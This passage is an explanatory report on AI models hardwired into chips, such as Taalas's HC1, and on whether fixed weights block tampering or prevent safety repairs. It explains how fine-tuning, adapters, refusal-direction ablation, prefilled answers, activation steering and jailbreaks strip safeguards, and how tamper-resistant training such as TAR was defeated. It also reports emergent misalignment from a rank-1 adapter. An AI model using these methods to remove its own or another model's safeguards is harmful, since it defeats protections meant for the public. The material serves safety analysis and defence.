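# AI models hardwired into chips: protection against tampering and the loss of safety updates

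## What is fixed and what can still change in a hardwired chip

A hardwired chip is a computer chip with the weights of one AI model built into its circuitry. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The factory fixes them when it makes the chip, which can then run only that model. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, trace the idea back to the 1980s and argue that it makes sense now because one general-purpose model can do work that once took many specialized ones. In February 2026 Taalas, a startup in Toronto, unveiled the HC1, a hardwired chip that runs Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for a single user, nearly ten times the previous best, and uses a tenth of the power.

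People build these chips for speed and low power use, and the effect on safety is a by-product. Nobody can rewrite the weights, so nobody can train away the model's safeguards or correct faults found later. How much each of these matters depends on what surrounds the weights and on who has the chip.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, arranged in tables. To answer a question, a program cuts the text into tokens, turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers, and multiplies that list by one table of weights after another. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. This process, called inference, does not change the weights.

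Training sets a model's weights. A program has the model predict the next token in real text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, usually with little data and computing power. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that declines certain requests. This safeguard is spread through the weights rather than stored in a separate part, and a second round of fine-tuning can remove it much as the first added it.

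Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without changing its original tables of weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside a fixed model. In the usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the chip computes Wx + B(Ax) instead of Wx, where W is the original table, x is the incoming list of numbers, and A and B are two thin tables produced by fine-tuning. A square table with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 for that table, meaning that A and B are 16 numbers wide, adds 131,072 weights, or less than one percent. The result is arithmetically the same as replacing W with W + BA. If a hardwired chip has room for an adapter, its model can therefore still be changed to some degree, even though the original weights are fixed.

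### How a chip holds weights that nobody can write

An ordinary AI processor keeps a model's weights in writable memory and fetches them again for each new token. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, estimates that for a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, fetching them moves 14 gigabytes and uses about 2.24 joules per token. Hardwired designs avoid most of this energy use by treating the weights as constants, and engineers have proposed several ways to do so.

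One way to hardwire a model's weights is to store them in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents are set by the patterns, or masks, that the factory uses to print the chip's layers. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard layout, a grid with one horizontal line for each address, one vertical line for each output bit, and a transistor at every crossing. The factory stores a 1 by connecting the transistor and a 0 by leaving it unconnected. To read an address, the chip switches on its horizontal line and reads the vertical lines. Each bit needs one transistor, compared with six in SRAM, the usual fast writable memory, and in a 7-nanometer process the read-only cell takes up about a third of the area of an SRAM cell. Other designs pack the weights more tightly. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits two weights into one transistor by restricting each weight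 to three possible values. *TOM* (2026) replaces the grid with logic gates that generate the stored bits, so zeros take up no area.

Another approach is to design the multiplication circuit around the weight. Multiplying a number by 0.375 is the same as adding a quarter of it to an eighth of it. In binary, dividing by four or eight only requires routing the wires differently, so Li's circuit for that weight needs a single adder of 16 gates, where a general-purpose multiplier needs about 250. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, encode the weight entirely in the wiring. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so they give each artificial neuron 16 regions, one per value, and run a metal wire from each input to the region for its weight.

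None of these structures has a write path. Wright and colleagues list what one would require: lines that carry new values to the memory cells, control circuits that switch between reading and writing, and often a higher-voltage supply for writing. In one comparison they cite, programmable cells are more than ten times as large as read-only ones. Designers leave out the write path to save area and energy, but its absence also makes the chip resistant to tampering. This protection is unusually strong because, while a software lock can have a bug and a password can leak, the chip has no circuits that could carry out a command to alter a weight. A well-equipped laboratory can cut or join individual wires on a finished chip, but fine-tuning would require changing millions of weights.

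Chips described as "hardwired" seldom fix the whole model. Liu and colleagues keep the embedding tables, which turn each token into its first list of numbers, in rewritable memory next to the chip, so some of the model's own weights can still change. Li suggests a hybrid that would hold part of the attention layers, 30 to 40 percent of all weights by his count, in SRAM to allow limited updates. Wang and colleagues pair 1.86 gigabytes of ROM with 288 megabytes of SRAM for adapters and for the running record of the conversation. These three designs exist only on paper, in simulation or in small prototypes. The HC1 has been built, and Bajic describes it as "largely hard-wired", with support for adapters.

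Hardwired chips can be divided into three kinds by whether they have writable memory for extra weights, called adapters, and which adapters they accept. A sealed design, such as Li's basic version, has no writable memory. An open-adapter design accepts any adapter that the chip's holder loads. A signed-adapter design accepts only adapters with a valid cryptographic signature from a key holder, such as the developer.

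### The layers around the weights

An AI product's output depends on more than the model's weights. The operator usually begins the model's input with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about tone, task and limits. The system prompt, the conversation so far and any attached documents make up the context. Sampling software uses the model's scores to choose each token. Many products also have filters, programs that check requests or answers and block what they classify as harmful. Most of this runs on the host, the ordinary computer that feeds inputs to the chip and receives its outputs.

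| Layer | Can it change after manufacture? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights in the circuitry | No | Nobody; the maker can only produce a different chip |
| Adapter, sealed design | No, there is no memory for one | Nobody |
| Adapter, open-adapter design | Yes | Whoever controls the host |
| Adapter, signed-adapter design | Yes | The key holder approves adapters; whoever controls the host loads them |
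| System prompt and context | Yes | Whoever controls the host; users add their own text |
| Sampling software | Yes if it runs on the host, as with Li; little or not at all if it is built into the chip, as with Liu and colleagues | Whoever controls the host |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Whoever controls the host |

Nearly every row of the table after the first depends on who controls the host. In Li's design, the host controls even more than the table suggests, because the chip does only the heavy multiplication. The host splits the text into tokens, works out which earlier tokens bear on the current one (attention), and picks the next token (sampling). For a model with 32 layers, it sends the chip 32 intermediate results per token and receives the full list of scores at the end. An owner who wrote their own host software could discard the tokens that normally begin a refusal and make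 the model continue from another word. They could also steer the model without changing any weights, by altering the intermediate results on their way back to the chip. Li's security analysis covers theft of the weights but not this kind of interference. A chip that performed attention and sampling internally would prevent most of it.

### Who has the chip

In the simplest arrangement, the model's developer runs the chip in its own data center and sells access over the internet. Taalas offers its first chip this way, through a chatbot and a programming interface, although Taalas made the chip and another company developed the model. The user's text and the chip's answers all pass through the operator's computers, so the user cannot switch off a filter running there, though they may find wording that it fails to catch. The operator can replace the filter overnight, keep logs, close accounts,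 or unplug the chips.

When the same chip is in a device owned by a member of the public, the filter is a program that the owner controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters released alongside a downloadable model are "trivial for users with access to the model to disable", and much the same is true of a filter running on a host computer that the chip's owner controls. The owner can delete the filter or move the chip to a computer that never had one; Li's design, for example, plugs into a laptop's standard connectors. A manufacturer can make this harder by locking the device's software, as phone makers do, but the lock is part of the host and shares its weaknesses. Building the filter into the chip's circuitry would keep it in place but make it as impossible to update as the weights.

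In a third arrangement, between those two, a customer such as a hospital or software company buys chips and runs them on its own servers. Taalas plans for this as well. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* describes a two-month process for turning a customer's chosen weights into finished cards that plug into a server. A filter on these servers restricts the customer's employees and clients, who can reach the model only through them. It doesn't restrict the customer, who controls the servers. The developer can require filtering in the contract and send out updates, but must rely on the customer to install them.

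### Two claims from one missing part

The holder of a hardwired chip cannot retrain its weights, and the developer cannot repair them, because the chip has no write path for the weights. As long as the weights stay in the metal, no design can block retraining by the holder without also blocking repair by the developer. Any circuit that could accept the developer's corrections would be a write path, and the design would then have to control who could use it. Signed-adapter designs try to do this.

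Even if the weights cannot be changed, some tampering and repair remain possible. A holder can still try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They can also remove filters, or load an adapter if the design accepts one. Developers can still work around flaws in the weights. Wright and colleagues expect repairs to fixed hardware to come "through external means", such as changed prompts or retrained processing layers before and after the fixed part. If that fails, the maker can sell or install a new chip. It is unclear how often a developer would want to replace chips. Li recommends hardwiring for models that need an update every one or two years, but concedes that Llama 3.1 followed Llama 3 after three months.

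The owner of a device controls the layers where workarounds are installed. A new filter or system prompt can help a good deal with bad medical advice or a tendency to flatter, but only if the owner is willing to install it. It does not stop an owner who wants the harmful output. In the developer's data center, the operator controls those layers. The missing write path still limits the operator's ability to repair the model, but it adds little protection against outside users, who could not reach the weights anyway unless the operator sold them fine-tuning as a service. It may add more against someone who stole the chips or an insider with access to the servers.

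### Compared with open-weight models

The closest existing parallel to a hardwired chip is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the standard worry that developers cannot recall such models and that users can get past their safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, if it found a hazard. Hardwired chips in public hands raise many of the same problems. The newsletter essay *AI baked into silicon* lists the parallels: no central oversight, no record of use, no way to revoke access, and no update if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability.

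It also names two differences. First, a model on a chip is harder to modify, and on a sealed design fine-tuning the weights is impossible. Second, a hardwired model is harder to copy. A downloaded model can spread to millions of machines at almost no cost, while each additional user of a hardwired model needs another physical chip, which somebody has to manufacture and sell. A recall is therefore at least conceivable, as with cars, though it depends on owners sending the chips back.

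Reading the weights out of a chip would undo both differences, since the thief could then fine-tune and copy them like any others. Li estimates that this would cost over $50,000, compared with about $2,000 for copying weights out of ordinary memory. The work involves stripping the chip layer by layer under an electron microscope, and he expects it to take three to six months. The $50,000 looks like a minimum, because it would cover at most ten days of equipment rental at the rates he quotes, $5,000 to $10,000 a day. However, he admits that measuring the chip's power consumption might recover the weights for less money. If the model cost many millions to train, a determined company or government would not be deterred by any of these costs, and it would need to succeed only once.

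Hardwiring keeps a model from being retrained only if its weights are unavailable elsewhere. The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, so anyone who wants it without safeguards can download it and fine-tune it on an ordinary computer. The chip would instead offer a malicious buyer volume at a low price. *AI baked into silicon* describes a hypothetical case in which someone hacks a few thousand inexpensive devices to get the equivalent of a data center for disinformation.

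## Open-weight models: the tampering that fixed weights would prevent

The value of fixed weights depends on how easily people can modify ordinary ones and how much harm results, and open-weight models provide evidence on both. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

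### How little fine-tuning it takes

Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that they could remove a model's refusals cheaply. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several of the early cases. Lermen and Rogers-Smith removed refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, by training adapters. Another group used 340 examples to do the same to GPT-4, whose weights were secret, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Even harmless training data weakened safeguards, especially examples full of lists or mathematics.

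Newer models are no harder to tamper with. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to make Google's Gemma-2-2B comply with more than 70 percent of harmful requests, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did about as badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) was a much broader test, with nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. It excluded any attack that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model would be little use to a criminal.

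Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size gave no protection, as 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 in a smaller trial. Attacks using adapters averaged 0.81, compared with 0.82 for retraining every weight, so a hardwired chip that accepts adapters could still be vulnerable to tampering.

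So few examples are enough because this kind of fine-tuning seldom teaches the model anything new. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that a model learns much that is relevant to harmful tasks during its original training. Safety training mostly adds refusals on top of that knowledge. Once the refusals are removed, the model is therefore only as dangerous as its existing knowledge makes it, unless the attacker also trains it to be more capable.

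### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tested both possibilities before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as it could. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

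The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, a good training system and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to raise its skill in biology and hacking.

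For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist questions, including some on laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. They compared the trained model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests.

The largest change came on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's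 model.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and in simulated networks every model failed every task unless the team gave it hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early on a promising approach.

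OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

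The study probably understates what an attacker could do. The team had limited specialist data, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it was. The reassuring verdict dates from 2025, and Wallace and colleagues expected that, at the current pace, even small open models might reach the "High" threshold.

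If OpenAI had kept the weights secret and sold gpt-oss only on sealed chips, the attacker could not have trained away the refusals. Removing them accounted for a large part of the gain in biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the rest to web browsing, which the chip's owner could still have added because a browsing tool runs on the host. In hacking, fixed weights would have prevented almost nothing.

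### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers of open-weight models cannot take away the write path, so some have tried to make the weights themselves resistant. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a prominent method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They begin with an ordinary safeguard, for instance one that scrambles the model's internal response to text about biological weapons. Then they train the model against simulated attackers. In each of 750 rounds, a program takes the current model and fine-tunes it on harmful material for 64 steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. It measures how much hazardous knowledge the attack recovered, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would recover less. In symbols, the program looks for weights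 θ that minimize

λ₁ · (average harmfulness of attack(θ)) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability in θ),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, against a protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where random guessing scores 25 percent. They compared TAR with earlier methods such as RMU, a form of unlearning.

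| Defense | Biosecurity questions, before attack | Biosecurity questions, after attack (average) | General knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR withstood attacks that defeated RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by more than 12 points. It was also less effective against some attacks that trained adapters. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals instead of hiding knowledge, helped only slightly. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model with ordinary safety training.

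Within months, other researchers broke TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Each attack recovered more than 60 percent accuracy at least once, close to the undefended model's accuracy. Slightly different training settings made the attacks succeed consistently. TAR seems to have worked largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and a more gradual start to training avoids that instability.

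They also found damage that the original tests had missed. On grade-school math problems, the protected model's score fell from 74 percent to 5 percent. It gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On a test of general harmful requests, it complied 32 percent of the time, up from 22 percent.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe such defenses the way testers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it cannot be opened.

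### Where software resistance stands in 2026

By that standard, current defenses rate poorly. Hossain and colleagues tested five published models with built-in defenses, then applied seven defenses themselves to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. The published TAR model did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only 18 percent on the general knowledge test, against 45 percent for the undefended model. Some defenses did help against a deliberately weak attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Booster, for example, cut the resulting score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses could still be useful against accidents, but an attacker could use more than 64 steps.

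In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested TAR and other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from the same family as the model in Taalas's HC1 chip. At four of five training speeds, they needed only about 66 to 126 steps to restore the hazardous knowledge that TAR had suppressed. At the slowest speed, the knowledge stayed suppressed for the full 510 steps, but an attacker can choose the speed.

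Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that better versions will fix this. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height represents the model's error. The largest safe step is about 1/L, where L is the surface's greatest curvature, so raising L slows training. They built a defense that raises L as far as the developer likes. It magnifies parts of some weight tables and inserts further tables that cancel the effect, so the model gives the same answers but learns extremely slowly. They then proved that an attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. The proof covers a broad class of defenses that slow training, including their own.

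Defenses built in earlier have shown more promising results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered most medical material out of the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Every 50 steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 0.1 million tokens against filtering alone and 2.09 million against the combined method, about 20 times as many. The advantage was threefold in the smallest model they tried and grew with model size.

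This is real progress, but an attacker could still undo the defense with about one ten-thousandth as much text as the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train the model. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

Another measure of tamper resistance is how much money it takes to defeat. Casper and colleagues report that, in outside tests, tamper resistance has held for at most several hundred fine-tuning steps, and note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one well-known experiment cost about $200. That experiment used small models, and larger ones would cost more to fine-tune.

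### A higher price or no write path

All these methods increase the number of training steps an attacker needs, but on a sealed chip the attacker can't take even one. The chip's protection doesn't depend on which training settings the attacker tries, whereas a different random seed defeats TAR. Leaving out the write path also preserves all of the model's general knowledge.

The chip's protection ends, however, if someone reads the weights out of the metal. Li estimates that this would cost at least $50,000, hundreds of times the cost of the fine-tuning attacks, but an attacker would pay it only once. Tamper-resistant training makes every copy of the weights somewhat harder to retrain, including extracted ones. A developer worried about extraction could use both the chip and this training, but would have to accept any effect of the training on the model's abilities.

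Casper and colleagues discuss a related idea called hardware locking, in which a model runs only on certified, secure chips. They expect it to be useful only in niche cases, partly because smaller developers may be unable to afford the specialized hardware. That objection applies less to hardwired chips, since companies already have a commercial reason to build them.

### When fixed weights add protection

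Even a completely sealed HC1 would not stop someone who wants Llama 3.1 8B without its refusals, since they can fine-tune a downloaded copy on a rented graphics processor (GPU). If the chip's holder wants a harmful model, fixed weights are an obstacle only when the weights are secret or the holder has no other suitable hardware.

Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can always tamper with an open-weight model instead. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss by what it added to the open models already available. By the same test, sealing a secret model in a chip denies an attacker only the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks. Casper and colleagues put the gap between leading closed and open models at six to twelve months. If the gap stays that size, sealing a leading model in a chip would protect something valuable at first but very little after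 a year, although the chip might work for many years.

Lack of hardware is rarely an obstacle to modifying a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on one GPU. It could be one for the largest models, which have trillions of weights and need many linked processors to run. A buyer might own hardwired chips for such a model, and even obtain a copy of its weights, but have no machine that could run a modified version. Fine-tuning the model takes even more memory than running it. Buyers could rent the processors, so lack of hardware would stop only those who cannot afford the rent or whom cloud companies turn away.

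Fixed weights also help against accidental loss of safeguards, even if the model is public. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes an honest developer who fine-tunes an open model for an ordinary purpose, weakens its safeguards without noticing, and then releases it to the public, including people with bad intentions. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites five earlier studies that found a few harmful examples, or even harmless data, can undo safety training. The damage from harmless data is usually partial. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning (higher is less safe). A sealed chip prevents this accident because its model can't be fine-tuned, but that also means the developer can't adapt it for the ordinary purpose.

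Similarly, a hacker who breaks into a hospital's server could sabotage an ordinary model by replacing its weights with a version that gives subtly wrong advice. They would not care that the original was free to download. With a sealed chip, they would have to redirect the hospital's questions to another model or tamper with the host's software. Both are possible, but the hospital could confirm that the model itself was intact by disconnecting the chip from the host and checking its answers to known questions.

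### What fixed weights leave untouched

Hardwiring preserves a model's safeguards, even poor ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 on Hossain and colleagues' scale before any tampering, so the owner of a chip with that model would have little need to fine-tune it. Similarly, OpenAI's team had no refusals to remove when they gave gpt-oss its hacking tasks.

People who run a model themselves can also get around its refusals without training it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that manipulating the prompt or the model's internal state takes far fewer resources than training. Kuo and colleagues tried two such methods on models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a defense meant to make a model deteriorate when someone fine-tunes it for harm. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

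One of these methods writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model. Anyone who controls the host can do that, but in its simplest form it had only a modest effect on the eight-billion-weight models. The other method, which was much more effective, cancels a pattern in the model's internal state that is associated with refusing. Kuo and colleagues did this by changing the weights, which a sealed chip would prevent, but earlier researchers got the same effect by altering the intermediate results as the model ran. The owner of a chip like Li's, which passes those results through the host, could probably do the same. If the chip kept them inside, the owner could use only the first, weaker method.

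Ordinary jailbreaks need no access to the machine. Some of the models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss also refused the questions about biological threats, but Wallace and colleagues got answers from these models with jailbreaks and repeated sampling, without changing any weights.

A user can also supply information that the model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues gave a textbook or scientific paper to a model that had never learned about biological threats. The model could then answer questions on the subject. It is unclear how much supplied documents can make up for missing knowledge, since human experts are better than novices at finding and using such material, and the same may be true of models. Fixed weights would not prevent this, because the documents enter through the prompt, and a chip must accept new text to be useful.

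Finally, an owner can give the model the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking problems. They thought a well-funded group could do this when searching published code for flaws, but that so many attempts would probably be too conspicuous against a live system. Hardwired chips would make each attempt faster and cheaper.

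## Taalas's HC1 chip: fixed weights with a writable adapter memory

Unlike Li's sealed design, Taalas's HC1 has writable memory that can hold a small adapter. How much protection the fixed weights still give depends on what such an adapter can do and who can make one.

### How Taalas built the HC1

Taalas stores the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM. The chip also has SRAM, which holds adapters and the key-value cache. The cache contains lists of numbers, called keys and values, that the model computes for each token it reads and reuses when it processes later tokens. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and also multiplies by it, but he wouldn't explain how. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip, which has 53 billion transistors and, at 815 square millimeters, is close to the largest that current equipment can print. It comes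 on a card that uses about 200 watts.

The figure of 17,000 tokens per second comes from Taalas's own test, in which the model read about 1,000 tokens and wrote about 1,000. Journalists have roughly confirmed it. *AI inference cast in silicon*, published by heise online, reports almost 16,000 tokens per second from the public chatbot. On the same model, it reports 1,936 for the specialist chipmaker Cerebras and about 230 for Nvidia's H200, a data-center GPU.

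Taalas gave up some accuracy for this speed. Meta released the weights with 16 bits each, and Taalas cut them to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. Bajic admits that this causes "some quality degradations". The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a Taalas contractor who works on quantization and fine-tuning, calls the effect on quality clear. The HC1 therefore runs a slightly different model from the one Meta tested, and safety results for the released model may not hold for the chip, especially since quantization can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Wright and colleagues suggest that programmable parts could correct for such differences between a trained model and its hardware version, and an adapter might do this on the HC1. Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit formats in its next generation.

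Taalas needs about two months to put a different model on the chip, and changes only two metal layers to do so. The chip has more than 100 layers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering customized chips for it in reasonable volumes. An adapter can reach an existing chip in a fraction of a second.

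AMD completed its purchase of Taalas for about $2.9 billion on November 17, 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Taalas had already announced the HC1's successor, the HC2, with deployment planned for the winter. Each HC2 chip should hold about 20 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model would need about 50 chips.

Google considered the same approach for its Gemini models but gave it up. Woo and Liu (2026) first reported the project in *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models*. The first design had the weights in the circuitry and came from Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google's Frozen v2 chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. Google reportedly dropped it because any one version of Gemini would be out of date too soon (James, 2026, *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen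 v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*). The replacement, planned for 2028, fixes parts of the model's structure instead of its weights. Google, or anyone else with the same access, could presumably still retrain and repair a model on that chip.

### The size of an adapter

An adapter changes the output of a fixed table W from Wx to Wx + B(Ax). On the HC1, the ROM supplies Wx and the adapter supplies B(Ax). A reduces the incoming list x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B spreads them over the output. At rank 16, the adapter can respond to only 16 features of x and push the output in only 16 directions, though training can determine which ones.

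If W turns n numbers into m numbers, A and B together contain r(n + m) numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with seven tables that people usually attach adapters to.

| Table in each layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Attention: keys | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Attention: values | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
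| Attention: output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward: two tables in | 4,096 | 14,336 each | 589,824 for both |
| Feed-forward: one table out | 14,336 | 4,096 | 294,912 |

The adapter has 1,310,720 numbers per layer and 41.9 million across the whole model, equal to about 0.5 percent of the model's weights. The key-value cache stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each of the 32 layers, or 65,536 for every token of context. At equal precision, the adapter therefore needs as much memory as the cache for 640 tokens, roughly a page of text.

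Taalas hasn't said how much SRAM the HC1 has, but at 16 bits per number and six transistors per bit, a rank-16 adapter needs about four billion transistors, less than a tenth of the chip's total. The 2,000-token conversations in Taalas's speed test need three times as much memory as the adapter. A chip with room for a short conversation therefore has room for an adapter too, so a maker can't block adapters just by limiting memory. The maker would have to leave out the circuits that apply an adapter or stop the host from loading one.

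Neither Bajic's announcement nor The Next Platform's account mentions any check on where an adapter comes from, so the HC1 looks like an open-adapter design. This matters little to the public for now, because they can use the chips only through Taalas's service, but it would matter to a customer who bought the cards.

### What an adapter can do for an attacker

Removing a model's refusals takes much less than rank 16. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, refusing depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal state. Kuo and colleagues used this finding in the more effective of their two attacks. To find the pattern, they average the internal state over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract. Call the result u, scaled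 to length 1. The attack removes from each table's output whatever part lies along u:

Wx − u(uᵀWx).

This has the form of a rank-1 adapter, where B is −u and A is uᵀW. In Llama 3.1 8B, two tables per layer write to the internal state, so the whole adapter needs about 852,000 numbers, or 0.01 percent of the model. (The original method also edits the token embedding table, which this adapter does not change.) The adapter requires no training. An attack that a sealed chip blocks therefore fits easily into the HC1's adapter memory. This is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' result that adapters strip safeguards about as well as full retraining does.

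Small adapters can also make a model worse in ways its owner might not notice at first. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on bad medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The adapter changed only one layer of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, but the model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. An intruder could therefore sabotage a hospital's assistant by changing its adapter, without altering the fixed weights.

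The evidence is more mixed on how well adapters can improve a model's abilities. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. Adapters did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when a dataset contained more information than they could store. In reinforcement learning on math problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The researchers explain that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, marked right or wrong, provide at most 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has nearly three million parameters in which to store it.

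*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which training just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights to 91 percent on grade-school math problems. Thirteen numbers can't contain much mathematics, so the training must have brought out skills that the model already had. An adapter can probably bring out dangerous skills in the same way, if the fixed weights contain them.

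Adding new knowledge takes more memory. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight when training repeats each fact many times. If this also holds for adapters, one with 41.9 million numbers could store about ten megabytes. That is a tiny fraction of what the full model knows, but it could cover several specialist handbooks. An attacker who already had those handbooks might find it easier to paste the relevant pages into the prompt.

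### What an adapter can do for repair

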